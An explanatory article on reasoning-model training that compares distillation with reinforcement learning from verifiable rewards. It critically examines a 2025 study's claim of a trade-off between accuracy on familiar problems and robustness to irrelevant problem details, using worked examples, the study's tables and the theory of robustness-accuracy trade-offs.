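# Accuracy on familiar tasks and causal robustness under distribution shift in reasoning models

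## Background: the claim and the terms it uses

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train such models in two main ways. In distillation, the model learns to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems itself, and the training algorithm rewards attempts that end in the right answer. Both methods raise scores on tests of mathematics and logic, but researchers disagree about whether both leave the model relying on the right parts of a problem.

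In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) described a "fundamental trade-off" between distillation and reinforcement learning. According to them, distillation gives higher accuracy on problems like the training problems, but makes the model rely more on features that merely accompany the right answer. Reinforcement learning normally raises accuracy too, but in their account it leaves the model less accurate than distillation does on familiar problems and more robust when the problems change. Later work disputes much of their account, and part of the dispute is over terms, since "causal" and "trade-off" each have several meanings in this literature.

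### Two ways to train a reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented example of both methods. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, without showing it any worked solutions. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the reasoning was in the required format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the team trained the main DeepSeek-R1 model by alternating reinforcement learning with training on example responses. The team also distilled several smaller models. So "distilled" and "RL-trained" often describe only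 the main stage of a model's training, and a comparison between two published models seldom isolates one method.

Distillation, in most of the studies here, is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT): training a model to reproduce given responses token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training algorithm minimises the negative log-likelihood of the example response, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write as a sum over its tokens. For a response of $T$ tokens the loss is

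$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the example response, and each $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token of the example. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The response consists of the reasoning followed by the answer, and the sum weights every token equally, so in a response of 3,000 tokens, the few that state the answer are a tiny share of what the model learns to reproduce.

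Yu and colleagues write that this objective, applied to long reasoning, makes a model internalise the causal structure of a solution. Fu and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about distillation. The formula alone doesn't show which conclusion is right, because a model can lower this loss by learning why each step follows or by learning which phrases usually come next.

RLVR replaces the example response with a check on the answer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the term to Lambert and colleagues (2024) and calls the method the dominant way of giving reasoning models their later training. The objective is the expected reward,

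$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

where the response $y$ now comes from the model itself. In the usual form, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, $r$ is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists two other checks that a program can make: whether code passes its tests, and whether a response obeys a constraint such as a required format.

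Most of the studies here use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. For $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

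$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets a normalised reward of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. The algorithm limits this change by clipping large updates and penalising the model for moving far from a reference copy.

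In Mroueh's general form, if a share $p$ of the attempts succeeds, a correct attempt gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With 6 correct attempts out of 8, a correct attempt gets +0.58 and a wrong one gets −1.73. Training therefore strongly reinforces rare successes on hard problems and strongly discourages rare failures on easy ones. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets 0, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

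An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt reaches the right number because two errors cancel, all its tokens get +1.73, including those in the faulty steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a process reward, in which a separate model scores each reasoning step.

The same paper puts SFT and GRPO into one formula, in which both methods adjust the probability of some text by a weight. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the weight is always 1. In GRPO, the model being trained generates the text, and the weight depends on the advantage, so it can be negative. Switching from SFT to GRPO therefore changes both where the training text comes from and whether wrong attempts count against the model. If an SFT-trained model and an RL-trained model behave differently, either change could be the reason. A developer can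 change only the source of the text, for example, by sampling from the model throughout training and fine-tuning it only on its correct attempts.

### Causal and spurious features

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, a test that adds clauses to grade-school word problems. The clauses look relevant but don't affect the answer. In one of the problems, reprinted in *DIMSUM* (2025), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of those are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

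The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185.

Changing the features of this problem one at a time shows which ones determine the answer. If Friday's count changes from 44 to 45, the answer changes from 190 to 193. If the number of small kiwis changes from five to nine, or the clause mentioning them is removed, the answer is still 190. Friday's count is a causal feature, a property of the problem that determines the correct answer (Fu and colleagues call such features "genuine"). A spurious feature is correlated with the correct answer in training but does not determine it.

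The spurious feature here is a pattern in how training problems use numbers, rather than a particular digit such as 5. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the problems models learned from contained only the information needed to solve them. In such problems, any number that appears belongs in the calculation, and a phrase like "but five of them" probably goes along with subtraction. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the number from that of the phrasing. It pairs each irrelevant clause that suggests a calculation with a clause that contains the same number but doesn't suggest one. A clause about a five painted on Oliver's basket would be an example of the second kind. If accuracy is lower with the first kind of clause, when length and digits are the same, the cause is the phrasing and not the extra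 number.

Causal robustness means keeping answers correct when spurious features change and causal features do not. For example, if the correct answer to a problem about counting kiwis is 190, a causally robust model answers 190 whether or not the problem mentions that some of the kiwis are small.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training problems and the test problems. Researchers test reasoning models under several kinds of shift, and not all of these tests measure causal robustness. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from two games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. In General Points, the player combines the values of four cards, using each once, to make 24.

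| Kind of shift | In training | In the test | The correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant addition | A word problem | The same problem with a clause that doesn't matter | Stays the same |
| Changed instructions or rules | Moves called up, down, left, right; jack, queen and king worth 10 | Moves called 1, 2, 3, 4; jack, queen and king worth 5 | Same move under a new name; often a new sum |
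| Harder instances | A 6 × 6 grid with one box; four cards | A 10 × 10 grid with two boxes; five cards | New, by the same rules |
| New domain | Mathematics problems | Logic problems | New, by other rules |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested a milder change, in which they kept a problem's wording and redrew its names and numbers.

The irrelevant addition is the cleanest test of causal robustness, because only a spurious feature changes and the correct answer stays the same. A changed rule alters a causal feature, which can change the correct answer. In a hand of jack, 8, 4 and 2, the values add up to 24 if the jack counts as 10. If it counts as 5, they add up to 19, and the player needs another way to make 24, such as (8 − 5) × 4 × 2. The jack's value never varied in training, so a model could ignore the sentence that states it and still answer correctly there. Lin and colleagues argue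 that this happened to their SFT models, which kept using the training rule after the prompt had changed it.

Failures on harder instances are more ambiguous. A model that solves small grids but fails on large ones may depend on a shortcut that works only on small grids, or it may plan correctly for twenty moves and then make errors. A model that fails in a new domain may lack the relevant knowledge. A drop in accuracy on either kind of test shows a lack of transfer, but it is weak evidence of reliance on spurious features unless the experiment rules out the other explanations.

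### Three meanings of "causal"

Causal robustness concerns the link between the problem and the answer. Much of the literature uses the same word for how far a model's answer depends on the reasoning text it wrote, which is called reasoning dependence here. Researchers measure reasoning dependence by replacing the chain of thought, for example with randomised reasoning, and checking whether the answer gets worse. Fu and colleagues measured both properties and treated them as closely connected.

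A model can have high reasoning dependence but poor causal robustness, though. It may write "five kiwis are too small, so subtract them", follow that reasoning faithfully, and answer 185 instead of the correct 190. Another model may work out 190 in its internal computation and give that answer whatever its chain of thought contains. That model is robust on this problem, even though its answer depends little on its written reasoning.

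The remaining meaning is skill at answering questions about cause and effect, which benchmarks such as CLadder and Corr2Cause test. In a Corr2Cause problem, the model reads statements about which variables are correlated and must identify the causal structure that fits them. A model could do well on such questions and still subtract the small kiwis, because causation is the subject of the questions, not a description of how the model solves them. A high score on Corr2Cause is therefore not evidence for or against the trade-off.

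### Three readings of "trade-off"

The most modest reading of the claim is that there is a gap between two training methods. Suppose a distilled model scores 80% on the original problems and 50% on the altered ones, while a model trained with RLVR scores 70% and 60% (invented figures). The distilled model is better on the original problems and the RLVR model is better on the altered ones, so a developer with only these two models has to choose. But this comparison covers only these particular training runs, with their data, teacher and length. Yu and colleagues warn that many conclusions about SFT for reasoning are still correlational. For example, longer chains of thought may also differ from shorter ones in structure, problem difficulty and which teacher wrote them.

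"Trade-off" can also describe a change during one training run, where accuracy on familiar problems rises as robustness falls. Lin and colleagues saw something like this when they trained on a single fixed wording of the instructions. Accuracy on the kind of problem used in training became solid, while accuracy under changed instructions typically rose briefly and then collapsed to nearly zero, with one exception among their combinations of model and game. In this sense of the term, the developer chooses when to stop training. Not every study finds this pattern. According to the survey by Yu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on unfamiliar problems first improved and then declined during SFT, while Ren and colleagues (2026) found that it dipped and then recovered. The survey suggests that differences between the tasks may explain this. If the dip can reverse with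 more training, stopping at its lowest point would make a temporary decline look permanent.

The strongest reading is that above some level of accuracy, any further gain must reduce robustness in every model, whatever the training method. The word "fundamental" suggests this reading. It is much harder to support because it covers all possible models, including those nobody has trained, and a single counterexample would refute it.

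A gap between two methods does not establish such a limit, because it shows only the results of two training runs. In the invented example, a third model could score 85% on the original problems and 80% on the altered ones without contradicting any of the four figures. A limit exists only if there are problems on which a model must use the spurious feature to reach the highest accuracy. The kiwi problem isn't one of them, since a model that ignores the detail about the small kiwis answers both versions correctly.

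## The study that reports the trade-off

Fu and colleagues' study, published in September 2025, extends an earlier conference paper by several of the same researchers. In that paper, *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the answers of ordinary language models come from the reasoning the models write, and found that often they did not. Worked examples in the prompt strengthened the link between reasoning and answer, SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened it, and making the model larger was not enough to repair it.

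Fu and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on reasoning models and added a test in which mathematics problems contain irrelevant numbers. The trade-off claim is based on that test, but much of the paper's broader case for reinforcement learning comes from the experiments on written reasoning, which measure something else.

### Intervening on the reasoning and the instruction

A reasoning model usually outputs a long exploratory part, which Fu and colleagues call the thinking, then a tidier set of steps, then the answer. They treated the instruction, the thinking, the steps and the answer as variables in a causal graph and asked which of the first three influence the answer. They changed one of the three at a time, held the other two fixed and checked whether accuracy fell. They replaced the thinking or the steps with randomised reasoning, and they added a misleading hint to the instruction,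 "I think the answer is w", where w is a wrong answer.

If accuracy is $A$ before the change and $A'$ after it, the relative average treatment effect is

$$\text{R-ATE} = \frac{A - A'}{\text{largest possible fall}}$$

In the paper's figures, the largest possible fall is $A$. Dividing by $A$ makes models with different starting accuracies comparable, so falls from 0.9 to 0 and from 0.7 to 0 both count as an effect of 100%. A rise in accuracy counts as an effect of zero.

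A small drop in accuracy could be due to chance, so Fu and colleagues applied McNemar's test, which uses only the problems whose result changed. If the intervention had no effect, about as many of these problems should go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The more lopsided the two counts are, the smaller the p-value. They drew an arrow from a variable to the answer when p was below 0.01.

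DeepSeek-R1's results on three-digit multiplication and nine-digit addition, with 500 problems each, show the procedure at work. Asterisks mark the significant effects.

| Condition | Multiplication: accuracy | Effect | Addition: accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.990 | | 0.996 | |
| Random thinking | 0.988 | 0.2% | 0.994 | 0.2% |
| Random steps | 0.652 | 34.1%* | 0.278 | 72.1%* |
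| Misleading hint | 0.982 | 0.8% | 0.978 | 1.8%* |

With random steps, the model solved 169 fewer of the 500 multiplication problems. Its accuracy fell from 0.990 to 0.652, a relative drop of 34.1%. It solved four fewer problems with the hint and one fewer with random thinking. In the causal graph, only the steps have an arrow to the answer.

R1's thinking may still affect its answers despite the 0.2% result, because the test holds the written steps fixed. The model wrote those steps after thinking, so they probably already include whatever the thinking contributed. The hint test has the same restriction. The model sees the wrong hint alongside reasoning it wrote without the hint, and only the answer can change. The test therefore doesn't penalize a model that would have reasoned its way to the wrong answer if it had read the hint first.

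### Four causal structures

Fu and colleagues sorted each model-task pair into one of four structures, depending on which arrows it had. For reasoning models, they counted a significant effect of either the thinking or the steps as an effect of the reasoning.

| Structure | Does the reasoning affect the answer? | Does the hint? | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons its way to the answer |
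| Common cause | No | Yes | The reasoning explains an answer the model had already settled on |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of reasoning and explaining |
| Isolation | No | No | The model recalls a memorised answer |

The paper's ideal is the causal chain, which combines causal robustness (ignoring the hint) with reasoning dependence (being thrown off by scrambled reasoning). A model that ignores both the hint and the scrambled steps would be perfectly robust in this test but miss the ideal. It would be classed as isolation, which the paper interprets as memorising.

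A few problems can also change a label. R1 is labelled a causal chain on multiplication but a full connection on addition because the hint made it lose four multiplication problems and nine addition problems. In the exact version of McNemar's test, losing eight problems and gaining none is significant ($2 \times 0.5^8 \approx 0.008$), while losing seven is not.

Tests with more problems can also detect smaller effects. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, the hint had an effect of 3.8% on FOLIO, a logic test with 204 problems, and 3.1% on LogiQA, a logic test with 600. Only the LogiQA effect was significant, so the model was classified as having the ideal structure on FOLIO, even though the hint hurt it more there.

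Low accuracy can hide an effect. The hint eliminated all of the base Mistral-7B model's accuracy on addition, a relative effect of 100%, but the result was not statistically significant, presumably because the model had got very few sums right without the hint. The study classified the task as isolation, as if the hint had made no difference.

None of this makes the measurements useless. The percentages carry more information than the labels do, though, and they sometimes point in another direction.

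### Results by training method

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model trained almost entirely with RLVR, both had the causal-chain structure on five of six tasks (83%). Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had it on three of six (50%). The ordinary chat models averaged 30%, but the best of them, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also reached 50%.

QwQ-32B, the 32B distilled model and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct all start from the same base model, so Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to training. But the gap is two tasks out of six, and the models' developers used different data and different amounts of it. DeepSeek-R1's 83% is even harder to attribute to one method, because its training mixed reinforcement learning with SFT.

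The distilled models missed the ideal nine times. The hint had a significant effect in all nine cases, and the reasoning also had a significant effect in eight of them. So the problem with distillation in these experiments is that a wrong hint sometimes influences the model's answer, and almost never that the model ignores its own reasoning.

Fu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning more directly by comparing one model before and after it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 2,000 steps on mathematics problems similar to those in MATH500, a standard test of 500 competition problems. The number of tasks with the ideal structure rose from one to four. The table shows the effects of random reasoning and the hint on each task.

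| Task | Effect of random reasoning, before → after | Effect of the hint, before → after | Structure after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% | Full connection |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% | Full connection |
| MATH500 | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% | Causal chain |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% | Causal chain |
| FOLIO (logic) | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% | Causal chain |
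| LogiQA (logic) | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% | Causal chain |
| Mean | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% | |

The logic results are the best evidence here for the paper's view. The model was trained only on mathematics, yet the hint's average effect on the three logic tests fell from 6.0% to 1.1%. On MATH500, the hint no longer had any effect. The effect fell more in a separate run that started from the base model, from 46.8% to 4.9% on ProofWriter and from 69.6% to 10.4% on LogiQA.

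In the Instruct run, however, the average effect of the hint on addition and multiplication rose from 6.8% to 14.7%. The effect on addition alone reached 58.1% at step 1,000 before falling. The count of ideal structures doesn't capture this increase, because both tasks were full connections before and after training. One of the three new ideal structures, LogiQA, reflects a change from 3.1% to 1.9%.

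In the reasoning column, the mean effect fell slightly after RLVR, and on MATH500, the task closest to the training data, it fell from 90.2% to 72.9%. This doesn't support the idea that RLVR makes answers depend more on what the model writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used a different measure on the same starting model and found that RLVR lowered reasoning dependence on 19 of 40 tasks. In the Instruct run, GRPO did improve resistance to misleading hints on some tasks.

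### MATH500-Noop and the relative drop

To test the claim about spurious features, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem in MATH500. They followed the method of GSM-NoOp, the test behind the kiwi problem, and called the result MATH500-Noop.

One of the original problems is to find $f(-2) + f(-1) + f(0)$ for $f(x) = \frac{3x-2}{x-2}$. The altered version adds "and given that a = 7 and b = −5". Neither letter appears elsewhere in the problem, so the answer is still $2 + \frac{5}{3} + 1 = \frac{14}{3}$.

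This test suits the claim better than the hint does, because the model reads the irrelevant material before writing fresh reasoning. If the extra numbers mislead that reasoning, the score falls. But "a = 7" doesn't suggest any particular calculation, unlike the clause about the small kiwis. A model that fails here may be trying to use every number in the problem, or the odd phrasing may have confused it. The paper also mentions no human check of the generated conditions. If some of them changed the answer, a model that interpreted them correctly would be marked wrong.

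The measure of reliance on spurious features is the relative drop, the share of original accuracy that a model loses on the altered problems:

$$\Delta\% = \frac{\text{accuracy on MATH500} - \text{accuracy on MATH500-Noop}}{\text{accuracy on MATH500}}$$

Suppose a distilled model scores 70% on the original problems and 49% on the altered ones, while a GRPO model scores 60% and 51% (invented figures). The distilled model is ten points better on the original problems but two points worse on the altered ones. Its relative drop is $21/70 = 30\%$, twice the GRPO model's $9/60 = 15\%$.

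A model can have a small relative drop and still perform poorly. One that scores 40% and 38% has a drop of only 5%, but it is less accurate than both of the others on both versions. Fu and colleagues therefore call a model's causality strong only if its accuracy is high on both sets. They describe a model that is poor at both as underfitted, meaning that it has learned few spurious features and few genuine ones.

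Over the 2,000 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's relative drop, the share of its correct answers lost when irrelevant conditions were added, fell from 39% to about 17%. This large change, measured in a single model during training, is the most persuasive result in the paper.

Fu and colleagues also argue that the relative drop and the causal structures measure much the same thing. Across the saved versions of the model in the two GRPO runs, the change in the number of ideal structures since the start of training had a correlation of −0.68 with the change in the relative drop (p = 0.065). They read this as robust evidence of a tight link.

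That reading overstates the evidence. The p-value is consistent with a calculation on eight points, four from each run, but two of those are the starting models. Their change since the start is zero on both measures by definition, so they provide no evidence of a link. With six points, a correlation of −0.68 would have a p-value of about 0.14. Successive versions of one model are also not independent. The link may well be real, but this is a weak test of it.

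### Distillation and GRPO on the same problems

The trade-off comes from a comparison of two copies of the base version of Qwen2.5-3B. Fu and colleagues trained both on OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, one by distillation and the other with GRPO. The distilled copy did better on MATH500, and the GRPO copy did better on MATH500-Noop. Fu and colleagues do not give the size of either difference in the text.

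The two copies trained on the same problems, but switching from SFT to GRPO always changes both the source of the training text and the treatment of wrong attempts. The paper does not include a third copy fine-tuned on its own correct attempts, which would help separate the effects of these two changes.

Differences in which problems each copy could solve without the irrelevant numbers might explain the result. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-3B and found that RLVR raised accuracy on the easier problems but lowered it on the hardest. If the distilled copy's extra correct answers were on hard problems, irrelevant numbers might reduce its accuracy more simply because it was less reliable on those problems.

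In an invented example, both copies solve the same 300 easier problems, and both still solve 270 of them with the irrelevant conditions added. The distilled copy also solves 50 harder problems, but only 25 of them with the conditions added. Its relative drop is then $(350-295)/350 \approx 16\%$, against 10% for the GRPO copy, although the two are equally robust on the shared problems. A difference in relative drop could therefore come from difficulty alone. But in this example the distilled copy still solves more of the altered problems, 295 to 270, whereas in the actual experiment it solved fewer. That reversal is better evidence of a difference in robustness than the relative drop is, because it means the distilled copy probably lost more of the problems that both copies could originally solve.

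Response length may also explain some of the distilled copy's losses. Distilled models tend to imitate their teachers' long reasoning, and an irrelevant condition may prompt a model to make further checks. Fu and colleagues cut responses off at 24,000 tokens in their main experiments. If the same limit applied here, some of the losses could be unfinished responses. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that the scores of several small reasoning models, including distilled ones, fell sharply when the permitted length was too short. Counting the unfinished responses on each version of the test would settle the question, but Fu and colleagues don't report that count.

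The comparison is also small, with one distilled model and one GRPO model, each with three billion parameters. On 500 problems, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. That figure accounts only for the choice of problems, not for how much the result would vary if the team retrained each model with a different random seed. No independent replication appears to have been published. The direction of the result is plausible, but the study is weak evidence of how distillation and RLVR differ in general.

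### Whether reinforcement learning gives up accuracy

Fu and colleagues write in their discussion that RLVR "sacrifices some accuracy" in return for robustness. This loss is only relative to distillation, since GRPO raised the mean accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct over the six tasks from 0.59 to 0.62.

Developers can also combine the two methods. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, for example, is a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained further with GRPO. Fu and colleagues found that it was more accurate than the distilled model on both MATH500 and MATH500-Noop, and more robust, with a smaller gap between the two scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues independently tested the same two models on MATH500 and also found an improvement, from 84.9% for the distilled model to 87.8% for DeepScaleR.

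The pair may be unusually favourable. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine RL-trained descendants of that distilled model and judged that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across their benchmarks. Most of the others showed no significant gain. So reinforcement learning after distillation can improve both scores, but not reliably.

The evidence against distillation is mixed as well. Fu and colleagues concluded that distillation makes no difference to causality, because the 32B distilled model and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each had a significant effect on three tasks and so each got three ideal structures. On average, though, the distilled model was more accurate (0.84 against 0.76) and less affected by misleading hints (an average effect of 2.5% against 5.3%). Most of the difference in the effect of hints comes from addition, where it was 2.2% for the distilled model and 19.7% for the other.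 On ProofWriter the distilled model did worse, at 6.1% against zero.

Part of that conclusion rests on a mean that doesn't match the paper's own data. The paper gives the mean effect of random reasoning as 55.9% for the Instruct model and 53.3% for the distilled model, and calls the change minimal. But the six values it lists for the distilled model average 68.4%, so either one of those values or the reported mean is a misprint. If the mean is wrong, the distilled model's answers depended on its reasoning considerably more than the Instruct model's did.

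SFT did better than RL in another kind of test, in which Hochlehnert and colleagues compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the American school contest. Oat-Zero-7B, a model trained with RL, scored 7.3 points higher than its base model on the 2024 problems but only 0.1 higher on the 2025 problems. OpenThinker-7B, trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gained 18.2 and 18.7 points over the model it started from. They concluded that RL-trained models overfit more and that SFT generalises better. This doesn't contradict the MATH500-Noop result, which concerns irrelevant clauses rather than new problems, but it counts against the trade-off study's broader statement that RLVR is the more robust method "under distribution shifts".

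Fu and colleagues also mean something weaker by "fundamental" than the word suggests. Right after describing the trade-off, they call for training methods that achieve both accuracy and causal reliability, perhaps by combining distillation with RLVR or by building causal signals into the objective, which suggests they don't think the trade-off is unavoidable. They suggest that the spurious correlations from distillation are "partially irreversible", because DeepScaleR still had plenty of them after its reinforcement learning. But the relative drop of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more than halved over 2,000 steps of GRPO, and nobody knows how a longer run, or one with irrelevant conditions in the training problems, would have affected DeepScaleR.

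### Memorised problems in Qwen2.5

Every model in the MATH500-Noop experiments descends from Qwen2.5, and there is good evidence that Qwen2.5 models have memorised parts of MATH500. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model reproduced none of the missing text word for word.

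Memorisation makes the relative drop harder to interpret. A memorised answer helps with the original problem, but an added condition changes the text and may interfere with recall. Some of the drop could therefore come from lost recall rather than a habit of using every number, though it is hard to say how much. Wu and colleagues tested 7B models, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed only 21.2% of the problems exactly, so the 3B models may have memorised even less. Memorisation also doesn't obviously favour either side of the controlled comparison, because the distilled copy and the GRPO copy started with the same memorised answers.

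It matters more for the claim that rewarding correct answers made the models robust. *Spurious Rewards* reports that GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with true rewards. Its proposed explanation is that clipping in GRPO can amplify behaviour the model already favoured, even when the reward carries no information. Wu and colleagues also saw gains from random rewards on MATH-500, but on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

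So a Qwen2.5 model can improve on MATH500 under GRPO without learning anything from the reward. Its relative drop could shrink the same way. If GRPO merely makes the model use a more careful way of working that it already had, the irrelevant numbers might reduce its accuracy less, whatever the reward. Fu and colleagues did not include a control run with random rewards, scored on both versions of the test, which would show how much of the fall in relative drop from 39% to 17% depends on rewarding correct answers.

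## Theory: must relying on causal features lower accuracy?

Comparing trained models can't show whether the trade-off is unavoidable, so theorists consider an ideal predictor that knows exactly how often each feature occurs with each answer. Whether that predictor needs a spurious feature depends mostly on whether the causal features fully determine the answer.

### When the causal feature leaves doubt

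In a constructed example, half the patients in a hospital have an infection, and a model must predict whether each patient is infected from two features. One is whether the patient was exposed to the infection, which is the cause. The other is the patient's ward, which is a consequence, because staff move infected patients to ward B. Exposure matches the right answer 80% of the time and the ward 90%, and the two features are independent given the right answer. A second hospital uses ward B for uninfected patients instead, so the ward matches the right answer only 10% of the time there.

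| Out of 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both features point to the right answer | 720 | 80 |
| Only the ward does | 180 | 20 |
| Only exposure does | 80 | 720 |
| Neither does | 20 | 180 |

In the first hospital, ward and exposure give different predictions for 260 patients, and the ward prediction is correct for 180 of them, so the most accurate predictor there always follows the ward. That predictor scores 90% in the first hospital and 10% in the second, while one that follows exposure scores 80% in both.

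A model that compromises by following the ward in a share $q$ of the disagreements scores $80 + 10q$ percent in the first hospital and $80 - 70q$ in the second, so each point gained above 80% in the first comes with a loss of seven points in the second. No rule that uses only these two features, without information about which hospital the data come from, can avoid this trade-off.

A model that sees many patients at once might be able to tell the two hospitals apart. Exposure and ward point the same way for 74% of patients in the first hospital and 26% in the second, and the model can measure this without knowing who is infected. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, built a method that uses such unlabelled statistics to choose the features for each environment. They also showed that it must fail when two different shifts leave the same statistics but require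 different features. A language model answering a single maths problem usually has no such batch to compare.

An early proof of an unavoidable conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their label $y$ is +1 or −1. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of $d$ other features is $y$ times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise. Alone, each of these is nearly useless, but their average predicts the label with over 99% accuracy once $\eta \geq 3/\sqrt{d}$. An adversary may then change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is enough to make the weak features look as if they came from the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

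$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that gets 99% of ordinary examples right gets at most 19% right under attack, and one that gets 96% right gets at most 76% under attack. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ gets 95% right with or without the attack.

In the proof, an adversary shifts the weak features of an example with label +1 and $x_1 = +1$ so that it looks just like an ordinary example with label −1 whose $x_1$ happens to be wrong. A classifier that correctly predicts −1 for the ordinary example will therefore get the attacked one wrong. More data can't help, because the two examples look the same. The bound requires $p < 1$, because if $x_1$ always equalled the label, a classifier could rely on it alone and lose no accuracy.

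Statisticians meet the same conflict as a choice between average and worst-case error. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, considers linear predictors with coefficients $b$ and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of environments, such as hospitals:

$$\min_b \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\big]$$

Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains every environment that neither acts on the outcome $Y$ directly nor changes how its causes produce it. Then the vector of causal coefficients gives the smallest worst-case error over $\mathcal{F}$. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Anchor regression* that this causal predictor is usually less accurate than ordinary least squares on the training distribution, sometimes by a wide margin, but that the error of least squares can grow without limit under strong interventions.

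That guarantee is worth the lost accuracy only if strong interventions happen. If the ward agreed with the right answer at least 80% of the time in every hospital, predicting from the ward would never be less accurate than predicting from exposure. Anchor regression is a compromise for such cases, with a parameter $\gamma$ that sets how large a shift the predictor should withstand. At $\gamma = 1$ it is ordinary least squares, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the causal coefficients if the variables marking the environments affect the outcome only through the features.

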